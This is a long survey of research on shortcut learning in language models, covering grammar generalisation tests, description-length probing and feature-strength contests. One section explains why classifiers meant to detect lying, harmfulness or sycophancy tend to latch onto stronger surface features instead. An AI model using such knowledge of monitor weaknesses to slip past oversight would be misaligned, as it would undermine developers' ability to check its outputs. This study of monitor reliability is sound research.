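On the ambiguous tasks, by contrast, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words showed a clear surface bias overall when the training data had no counterexamples. Only RoBERTa-base chose the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. The four linguistic properties were available by about 100 million words of pretraining, but a general preference for them appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion. For the "-ing" property, the gap is at least a thousandfold.

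The controls don't measure extractability, and they are a fairly lenient test of availability because each model had thousands of labelled sentences to learn from.

The preference also varied with the surface property. Most models ignored sentence length and used the linguistic rule even without counterexamples. They strongly preferred title case to any linguistic property. Only RoBERTa-base usually chose the linguistic rule when the competing rule was whether the sentence contained "the". An average over the 20 tasks therefore depends a good deal on which surface properties the designers included.

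The evidence for a late change in preference comes from one model, RoBERTa-base. Unlike the other twelve models, it was pretrained partly on news, web pages and stories, and no model was pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues point out that ELMo and BERT, the first pretrained models to do very well on language understanding, learned from amounts of text in or near this range. They suggest that pretraining may help little below some threshold. That would fit their results, but the difference in the kind of text could also explain part of the change.

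### What a few counterexamples changed

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent) with counterexamples, which included both kinds of conflict example.

| Words of pretraining | Preference without counterexamples | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | change not complete even at 1% |
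| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | mixed, often linguistic | already changing at 0% |

With 0.1 percent counterexamples, a model that follows the surface rule makes only ten errors in 10,000. It could remove those errors by memorising ten sentences, so the training data only weakly favour switching to the linguistic rule. RoBERTa-base often switched anyway, which suggests that it already preferred the linguistic rule almost as much as the surface rule. Models with less pretraining usually did not switch after seeing the same ten sentences, even when they had passed the control task.

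A model can give up a shortcut without adopting the intended concept. In the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base adopted the linguistic rule with 0.1 percent counterexamples in its fine-tuning data, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only at 1 percent. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never learned to use the verb.

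It is uncertain how far these thresholds apply to ordinary tasks. The sentences come from templates with a vocabulary of about 3,000 entries, and many are implausible, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". The models are all small encoders, with at most 125 million parameters. Most importantly, the intended concepts are much simpler than entailment. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa-base still relies on surface rules in entailment, even though it prefers linguistic features overall on MSGS, and they expect that models would need more data to prefer such complex concepts.

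### The same tests on a larger model

If the amount of pretraining were decisive, a model with far more of it should score well above RoBERTa-base. The BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to pretrain language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, provided a test of this. The organisers evaluated the submissions on six of the ambiguous MSGS tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 70B, which Meta pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for each task.

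| Model | Pretraining text | Average of six tasks | "-ing" main verb against "the" | "-ing" main verb against "the" before "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| ELC-BERT, small track | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Boot-BERT | 100 million words | −0.22 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
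| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.30 |

Llama 2 has more than 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base but still preferred the surface rule on average. If its accuracy was similar for both labels, its score of −0.77 means that it classified only about 12 percent of the test sentences by the main verb. But it preferred the intended concept, with a score of 0.93, when that concept was the control construction and the shortcut was the word "the".

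RoBERTa-base's scores look worse than in 2020, partly because the six tasks leave out sentence length, the surface property that models rarely used. Its scores of 0.46 and 0.36 on two of the three tasks involving "the" agree with the earlier result, but its score of −0.95 on the third does not. The organisers had removed sentences with words that were rare in the competition's text, and their fine-tuning settings may also have differed.

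ELC-BERT did better than either large model with a tiny fraction of the text. It went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, so it saw about as many training samples as BERT did. Warstadt and colleagues credit its high scores to changes in the architecture. But Boot-BERT, which builds on the same basic architecture and used the same text, scored −0.99 on a task where ELC-BERT scored 0.71. Boot-BERT's score also rose from −0.99 to 0.96 when only the competing surface property changed. Results this unstable are hard to attribute to any one feature of a model's design or training.

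Most submissions to the competition preferred surface rules. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes from this and other tests that models pretrained on little text systematically follow surface rules. That holds for most of the submissions, but "systematically" is too strong for ELC-BERT. Some of the other failures the paper reviews may have a different cause. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words barely beat chance at telling well-formed questions from malformed ones, so they may lack the relevant structure altogether.

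### Structure and word order in later experiments

The amount of text might matter less than whether it shows why grammatical structure is needed. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* by training GPT-2-small from scratch in two stages of 50 million tokens. For the second stage, they used English text after removing sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where another noun stands between subject and verb. The remaining text fits both the rule "the verb agrees with its subject" and the rule "the verb agrees with the nearest noun".

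When the first stage was English without such evidence, the model preferred the correct verb form in 56 percent of artificial test pairs, where chance is 50 percent. This rose to 61 percent when half of the first-stage sentences supplied the evidence. The gain was under 2 points with German in the first stage and about half a point with Japanese. Even with English in both stages, the transfer failed if the stages used different codes for the same words. The model therefore seems to have tied what it learned about structure to particular words. However, these models are very small and were trained on little text.

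Larger models do show signs of generalising by structure. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024), people and ChatGPT saw one example of words being deleted from a sentence, then had to do the same to a new sentence. A single example fits many rules, including deleting the words at certain positions, but both people and ChatGPT deleted complete grammatical phrases more often than chance. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) found that language models use different internal components for grammars based on nested phrases and grammars based on word position, and confirmed this by disabling components. The components for nested grammars were also active when the words were invented, which suggests that they don't depend on meaning. This is evidence that structure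 is available to a model, but it doesn't establish which rule the model would adopt from ambiguous training data.

Experiments with invented words test that choice more directly. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, taught BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT two new nouns from 12 sentences with a familiar verb, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". Across 78 other constructions, including passives and questions, the models placed the nouns correctly 81 to 89 percent of the time, against a chance level of 50 percent. With an invented verb, they did well only where the nouns kept their order relative to the verb, and did poorly in passives, where the order reverses.

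Wilson and Frank (2026) gave people and newer models the same task in a follow-up, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*. The training sentences had the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___", with names of white things as subjects and red things as objects. No known English verb has this restriction, so people and models couldn't rely on the meaning of an existing verb. The training sentences fit both a rule about subjects and objects and a rule about which noun comes first. Only passives such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___" distinguish the two rules.

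People carried the pattern over to the passive with no reliable loss of accuracy. Every model, including Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 2.8B, did worse on passives than on actives. Replacing the nouns with buildings and vehicles, which suit a few rare verbs such as "shelter", did not remove the difference. The models succeeded only when the new verb, "blork", could take on a meaning like that of an existing verb. Although they had seen the passives of many verbs in pretraining, they did not extend the pattern to a new verb from its grammar alone. The largest model tested has 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

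## Ease of extraction and counterevidence as predictors of what a model uses

In the grammar experiments, the result depended heavily on which shortcut competed with the grammatical rule. Lovering and colleagues tried to predict such results for each pair of intended concept and shortcut, using two quantities. The first is how easily the model can learn to detect the intended concept compared with the shortcut. The second is the amount of evidence against the shortcut, measured as the share of fine-tuning examples that have the shortcut without the intended concept. They hypothesized that the easier the intended concept is to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer of these counterexamples a model needs before it uses the intended concept.

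### Counting ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced a probe's final accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the sentences, because accuracy does not show how much training the probe needed. If the sender and receiver share a classifier, sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This is about 0.01 bits when the probability is 99 percent, 1 bit when it is 50 percent, and 6.6 bits when it is 1 percent.

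Bob does not start with a trained classifier, so the two of them build it as they go:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same classifier, from the same starting weights, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that classifier to send the labels of the next block.
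4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length, or MDL:

*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1, given its sentences)

Here *n*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ is the classifier trained on blocks 1 to *i*. Voita and Titov put 0.1 percent of the data in the first block and then roughly doubled the training data at each step.

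If a classifier predicts 1,000 yes-or-no labels, guessing at chance for the first 100 and then giving each correct label 99 percent probability, the total is about 113 bits. If it needs 500 labels to reach that point, the total is about 507 bits, although its final accuracy is the same. A low total therefore means that the classifier learned the property from little data.

Voita and Titov showed that this can matter in practice. They trained probes on the word vectors of ELMo, a pretrained model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they assigned a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict that. On ELMo's context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), because it could memorise each word's label. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send,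 compared with 173 for the real ones.

Another way to compute a description length is to send the classifier's weights and then the labels, so a complicated classifier adds more to the length than a simple one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Blier and Ollivier in which this method often gave loose estimates, while the block-by-block method gave tighter ones that agreed better with how well models generalised. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

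### A contest between numbers

Voita and Titov froze the pretrained model and trained only the probe. Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change, so their MDL measures how quickly the model itself learns to detect a property. For the shortcut, they train the model to tell shortcut-only examples from examples with neither property. For the intended concept, they train it to tell shortcut-only examples from examples with both. They then define relative extractability as

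MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended concept).

A ratio above 1 means that the intended concept is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2 in the sequence. The 200,000 training sequences initially had either both the shortcut and the intended property or neither, and they replaced between 0 and 50 percent of these sequences with counterexamples.

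| Intended concept | MDL of the shortcut (kilobits) | MDL of the intended concept (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with the same number twice | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Has the same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last number | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

When the intended concept was "contains a 1", counterexamples making up 0.1 percent of the data were enough to bring the error to zero. The error was zero even on sequences with a 1 and no 2, although the training data contained no such sequences and was also consistent with the rule "answer yes only if both numbers occur". When the intended concept was "first equals last", the network still followed the shortcut when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

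This fits the hypothesis, but the test is coarse. Three of the four ratios are almost the same, and Lovering and colleagues say that more properties with a wider spread would help. For two of the concepts, encoding the 200,000 yes-or-no labels with the network took more than the 200 kilobits needed to send them with no classifier. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the network made confident mistakes on the next block after training on a small one. The failure on "first equals last" therefore shows what happens when a network can hardly learn the intended concept from a moderate amount of data. BERT's situation was different because pretraining had already supplied much of the relevant grammar.

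### Twenty contests in English

The language experiments are closer to that situation. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The intended concepts were three kinds of grammatical rule: subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items (words like "ever" that need a negation or something similar in the right place), and filler-gap dependencies (where a word like "what" requires a missing object later in the sentence). They paired these rules with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

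| Intended concept | Example shortcut | Both properties (grammatical) | Only the shortcut (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with its subject | Noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" is in a context that allows it | Sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
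| "What" goes with a missing object | Main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Variants of these templates gave 20 datasets, each starting with 2,000 sentences. The same rule can be easier or harder to learn than the shortcut it is paired with, depending on the shortcut. In one agreement dataset, grammatical sentences begin with particular words such as "often". BERT needed 12 bits for this shortcut and 181 for agreement, a ratio of 0.07. In another dataset, the shortcut is that the verb agrees with the noun just before it. BERT needed 319 bits for this shortcut and 173 for agreement, a ratio of 1.8.

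Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five types of model at seven rates of counterexamples, from 0 to 50 percent, and averaged each model's F-score over all rates and test groups. They then computed Spearman correlations between this average and the description lengths. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

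| Model | MDL of the intended concept alone | MDL of the shortcut alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 (not significant) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the ratio predicted performance better than either description length alone. On datasets with a high ratio, models rejected the shortcut-only sentences even when their training data contained none. How accurately a model could learn each property separately did not predict its performance. This helps explain why probing studies kept finding grammatical knowledge in models that then failed the challenge sets.

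The GloVe network, the only one of the five models not built on a pretrained language model, is a weak test because its results hardly varied. It learned only 11 of the 20 tasks, most of them only when half the training data were counterexamples. T5, a Google model from 2019, is a more serious exception, because the MDL of the intended concept predicted its performance much better than the ratio did, and the MDL of the shortcut did not predict it. Lovering and colleagues also tried an older measure of performance, the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model solves the test almost perfectly. The ratio still predicted BERT's results on that measure (the correlation was −0.79, negative because a model with a higher ratio needs fewer counterexamples), but for GPT-2 the correlation weakened to −0.29 and was not significant.

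A model could get a perfect score in these experiments and still use the shortcut, by answering "grammatical" only when both the shortcut and the intended concept are present. The test sets contain no sentences that have the intended concept without the shortcut, because such sentences are often hard to write. For instance, "ever" is grammatical only near words such as "no", so a model can use a memorised list of those words as a shortcut.

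### How well a feature predicts and how available it is

Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown extractability to be a cause. They measured how easily models learned existing properties but did not vary that ease. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did vary it in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, but in image classifiers and small networks rather than language models. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). Predictivity corresponds roughly to the evidence in Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. For example, if 10 percent of the training examples are counterexamples, the shortcut gives the right answer on the other 90 percent.

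In the simplest experiment by Hermann and colleagues, each input is the sum of two features, each pointing in its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Multiplying a feature by a larger constant makes it more available but no more informative, since an ideal classifier could undo the multiplication. The researchers gave the intended feature a predictivity of 90 percent and varied the shortcut. Neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so even an ideal classifier may give the shortcut some weight. They counted only the reliance beyond that as bias.

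When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger multiplier. When the shortcut's multiplier was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones when the shortcut's multiplier was 64 times that of the intended feature and predictivity was 85 percent. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce a clear bias.

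Hermann and colleagues also derived this result mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the multipliers of the two features, and let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the distances of their class averages from zero, which grow with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to changes in the availability of either feature. In a network with the common ReLU activation, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

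*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂².

The network therefore relies more on the feature with the larger product of *a* and *μ*, which can be the less predictive feature if it is amplified enough. The derivation assumes that examples of each class lie close together and replaces part of the ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation.

The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures in which the colour of a square was the intended feature and the colour of a circle was the shortcut. Enlarging the circle made the classifier rely on it more, even when the square predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, where the background often matched the type of bird, they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Each change improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background did not match.

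These experiments show that availability can cause a network to use a shortcut, but not how much of BERT's behaviour availability explains, because no one scaled the importance of "is the subject" inside BERT. Lovering and colleagues suggest running a comparable test for language by training a model on sentence parsing, checking that this lowers the MDL of the grammatical concept, and then seeing whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

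### Explanation or restatement

One objection to the hypothesis is that it may only relate two measurements of the same behaviour. To measure the MDL of the intended concept, Lovering and colleagues fine-tune the model to distinguish sentences with both properties from sentences with only the shortcut. To measure its use, they fine-tune the same model and test whether it distinguishes the same two groups. A model that learns the distinction from few examples when MDL is measured will probably do so when use is measured, so a correlation between the two would be little evidence of competition between properties. T5's results fit this objection, since only the MDL of the intended concept predicted its performance.

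The results for RoBERTa are harder to dismiss because its performance varied with how easy the shortcut was to extract, which the objection gives no reason to expect. The shortcut's ease may have mattered most because the grammatical rules were all about equally easy for RoBERTa, at 8 to 21 bits, while the shortcuts ranged from 3 to 45. The datasets without counterexamples are also evidence against the objection. Models can't learn from them that the shortcut sometimes fails, but they still used the intended concept when it was easier to extract than the shortcut. So the hypothesis does predict, from separate measurements of each property, which one at least some models will use.

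However, the ratio seems to be a useful predictor only within one model. When the rule was agreement and the shortcut was an opening word such as "often", RoBERTa needed 16 bits for the rule and 6 for the shortcut, a ratio of about 0.4, which is much better than BERT's 0.07. The gap was also narrower for RoBERTa on every other dataset where the shortcut was more than twice as easy as the rule for BERT to extract. If the ratio meant the same thing in both models, RoBERTa should have needed clearly fewer counterexamples on these datasets, but Lovering and colleagues report that it performed on par with BERT overall.

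Very short codes may be part of the reason. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) apply block-by-block coding to fine-tuning. From the bits used to encode the labels while the model is learning, they subtract the bits the final model would need for the same labels. The difference measures how much information fine-tuning has stored in the model's weights. Their toy models show that learning the answer format produces an early effect separate from learning the ability itself. If several of RoBERTa's 6 or 16 bits are used to learn which label means "grammatical", this fixed amount pushes the ratio towards 1 for any pair of properties. More generally, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that the usual definition of probing has led to paradoxical results.

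Even a reliable ratio would leave open why a learner should prefer the property that is easier to extract. Accounts based on gradient descent look for the reason in the training process, while another possible reason is compression. Suppose it takes *C*ₛ bits to describe the shortcut and *C*ₜ bits to describe the intended concept, and that each of *m* counterexamples costs *b* bits to record as an exception to the shortcut. The intended concept then gives the shorter description of the training labels when

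*m* · *b* > *C*ₜ − *C*ₛ.

On this view, a model needs more counterexamples to use a harder concept, as Lovering and colleagues found, and without counterexamples it always uses the simpler property. The view also implies that the number of counterexamples matters, not just their share of the data. A rate of 0.1 percent means 200 counterexamples among the number sequences but only about two among the English sentences, so the rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

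*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares total description lengths for different features and dataset sizes, and checks the predictions against trained neural networks. The shortest description matched the networks' performance on the dominant feature. But the theory predicts that a learner will drop one feature entirely when another gives a shorter total description, whereas the networks shifted gradually and used both features during the transition. Compression therefore gives a reason for the general trend but doesn't predict the gradual shift.

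Neither extractability nor evidence can explain the differences among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, since both were the same for every model. Lovering and colleagues did not measure the two description lengths for word overlap in MNLI, the case that prompted the hypothesis, so it is also unknown whether the ratio would have predicted BERT's average score.

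## Contests between pairs of text features in current language models

Lovering and colleagues compared 20 pairs of properties, all involving a rule of grammar. A 2026 study of feature strength compared hundreds of pairs, mostly in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The features in the 2026 study include some that AI developers try to monitor, such as lying and harmful advice.

In one contest, the researchers fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of ordinary prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, the two combinations missing from training, and it sorted them by language rather than by whether they contained code. When the researchers named the distinction between code and prose in the prompt, the model learned to sort by it, which shows that it could tell the two apart.

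### One score per feature

Each contest uses the four cells familiar from the grammar experiments, two for training and the two with conflict examples for testing.

Some of the 37 features are planted marks, such as the word "walnut", text in capitals and leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits). Others concern style and structure, such as formality, hedging or telling a story, and a few concern content, such as asserting something false. The researchers could build all four cells for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each of these pairs in both orientations, which made 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish went with code in one contest and with prose in the other.

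Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the right values for both features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so a model couldn't infer the label from the topic. The only description of the task was that each passage belonged to category X or category Y.

The researchers compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on the original model's activations. One probe used the average activation over the passage, and another used the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

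In a conflict cell, one label agrees with feature *A* and the other with feature *B*. The researchers measured how strongly a classifier favoured *A* by averaging the log-odds over the two conflict cells:

*D*(*A*, *B*) = average of ln [*P*(label that agrees with *A*) / *P*(label that agrees with *B*)]

The unit is the nat. A value of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 for the label that agrees with *A*, and a negative value means that *B* won. The researchers then looked for one number *s* per feature, its strength, such that

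*D*(*A*, *B*) ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes. When *A* beat *B* and *B* beat *C*, *A* also beat *C* 98.4 percent of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7 percent with probes. Passage length predicted the winner only 53 percent of the time, so it can't account for the ranking.

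Unlike extractability, feature strength is calculated from the outcomes of other contests, so it predicts which feature will win but doesn't explain why that feature is strong. For the probe on averaged activations, a feature's strength closely follows how far it shifts those activations. This relationship is much weaker for fine-tuning.

Some results also can't be explained by giving each feature a single strength score. When the researchers trained a model on passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, it learned to sort them by mood. When they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned to sort by confidence. Both contests used the same two features, so a fixed difference in strength can't explain the reversal. The researchers found no conclusive explanation.

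When the two features were similar in strength, the model gave nearly every passage the same label in about 40 percent of fine-tuning runs. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature won, much as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models diverged.

People designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems carried out most of the work and often misunderstood their instructions. The researchers did not review the code in detail. They worry most about how the AI systems generated the passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80 percent.

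### Why a lie detector might detect something else

The strongest features include leetspeak and the language of the text, which run through a whole passage. The weakest include lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI. A developer who trains a classifier to detect lies could therefore easily get one that detects some other property of the lies in the training data.

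Making the weaker feature more conspicuous had only a small effect. In the contest between lying and emotional tone, the researchers rewrote the false passages so that every sentence was an absurd lie. One passage described, in a flat tone, how clockwork engines under the Atlantic produce the tides. The model still classified it by its tone. Across 380 pairs, such changes moved the fine-tuned model towards the weaker feature by 3.7 nats on average. That was enough to change the winner in 58 percent of near-ties, but in decisive contests the stronger feature led by 10 to 30 nats. The probe moved by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of its 663 contests. Hermann and colleagues made image classifiers switch features by enlarging a circle, but these text features were much harder to strengthen.

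Lying may lose partly because a model this small is poor at recognising false statements, so the concept is hardly available to it. This explanation is less plausible for a claim about clockwork tides than for a subtle error. The researchers repeated the contests for the safety-related features in Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. All of these features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became fairly competitive.

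In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had also found that larger models were not always more robust to shortcuts, based on tests of three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned BERT to recognise four emotions in text after inserting the word "honestly" more often for some emotions than for others. BERT's accuracy was 91 percent on test data with the same pattern and 20 percent when they reversed it. Reversing a pattern of formal and casual wording lowered accuracy nearly as much, from 89 to 30 percent. A shortcut based on content had a smaller effect in a task about beer reviews. Reviews with high ratings for palate tended to include remarks about aroma, and those with low ratings tended to include remarks about appearance. Reversing this pattern lowered accuracy from 79 to 66 percent. These figures come from different datasets, so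 they don't give a strict ranking of shortcuts.

### The ranking in other models and kinds of training

To check whether the ranking depended on quirks of Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers compared it with rankings from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using 100 pairs. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, where the order was similar but some features changed places. These models come from three developers and differ in their pretraining text, so a quirk of one training set is unlikely to explain the ranking.

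The researchers also tested training methods that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. They trained a reward model, which learns to score answers from preferences between them, on data where the better answers also had a particular style. The style features that won the labelling contests also won here. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, produced the same winners as ordinary fine-tuning for the pairs of features the researchers compared.

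The researchers also taught the model to respond in one way to one class of passage and in another way to the other, for example cheerfully and gloomily. On conflict examples, its tone depended on the same feature that had won the labelling contest.

However, the results for preferences and the model's own writing come from an earlier set of 21 features. The comparisons for DPO and for the model's responses also used pairs with a clear gap in strength, where agreement is easiest. Probes and fine-tuned models agreed less when the design included six correlated features at once, so the ranking may be less useful for real training data with many overlapping cues.

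### Three ways to help the weaker feature

A trainer who knows what the model should learn can say so in the prompt. To favour the use of numbers, for instance, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form. Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in most of the 1,326 combinations of a feature pair and a named feature. When the named feature had been losing, the model usually relied on it more, though not necessarily enough for it to win. The model relied less on some very strong features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, probably because they had little room to gain.

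Naming a feature in the instruction barely changed the probe's results, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have changed how the model represented the passage. The fine-tuned model's answers therefore changed while its representation stayed much the same. The method resembles inoculation prompting, in which trainers name a harmful behaviour during training to suppress it elsewhere.

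In Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked well for all the safety-related features, including lying. A short instruction is very unlikely to have taught the model what a false statement is, so its failure without the instruction was probably what Min and colleagues called a missed connection. The benefit may depend on keeping the instruction in the prompt, because Gao and colleagues removed their written principle before testing and saw almost no improvement in how their models handled misleading entailment pairs.

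Counterexamples also work without an instruction. The researchers added conflict examples from both missing cells, labelled by the weaker feature, and found that the effect depended on the number of these examples rather than their share of the training data. This held for both probes and fine-tuning, and the compression account predicts it. A trainer who doubles a dataset would therefore not need to double the number of counterexamples.

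Sometimes a trainer can find only one kind of counterexample, so a rule that combines both features can still fit the training data. If the data contain Spanish code labelled X and English prose labelled Y, and the trainer adds English code labelled X, one such rule is "answer X if the text contains code or is Spanish". It would mislabel Spanish prose, the one combination missing from training.

The researchers tried this with all 663 pairs. The third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the model handled the fourth cell correctly in 69 percent of cases. The method consistently failed when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The method also had almost no effect when the shortcut changed the whole text, as leetspeak does. So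 it works worst for the features developers most want a monitor to detect. For those features, developers would also need conflict examples of both kinds or a clear instruction.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

People also teach language models by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged, and the examples can be just as ambiguous as a training set. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave 16 ambiguous examples to OpenAI's base GPT-3 model and to text-davinci-002, a version further trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, the label was 1 for positive film reviews and 0 for negative restaurant reviews. The label a model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it is using sentiment or topic.

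The base and instruction-tuned models both strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a word like "food". Neither had a clear preference on comments that might be toxic. They differed on tasks with two pieces of text, such as entailment. On examples where word overlap and entailment conflicted, the base model followed overlap about 70 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 39 percent. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. If so, the model could have recognised entailment as a familiar task without working out the rule from the 16 examples.

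They then tried to steer each version towards the dataset's own label (such as entailment) or the competing feature (such as length). The first row below gives the percentage of conflict examples on which the model followed the desired feature before steering. The other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Own label, base model | Own label, instruction-tuned | Competing feature, base model | Competing feature, instruction-tuned |
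|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Written instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples replaced by conflict examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The averages for the dataset's own label exclude sentiment, which both versions already used almost all the time. Instructions hardly helped the base model but did help the instruction-tuned one. Even eight conflict examples out of 16 often failed to overcome a strong preference, though they should have been enough for a learner that only looked for a rule fitting its examples to find the right one.

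The averages hide large differences between features. With meaningful label words, the instruction-tuned model switched from entailment to the genre of the text, and its use of genre rose from 29 to 96 percent when the genres were government documents and fiction. An instruction to use word overlap lowered its use of overlap by 4 points, while conflict examples raised it by 13. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning, such as overlap and length, are hard to promote by any of these methods. This is reassuring when entailment is the intended feature, since overlap is usually the shortcut, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted to sort texts by length.

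Unambiguous examples also help newer and larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts whose examples fit several plausible rules with prompts whose examples point more clearly to one. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were consistently more accurate with the clearer prompts on both tasks, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples increased from two to eight.

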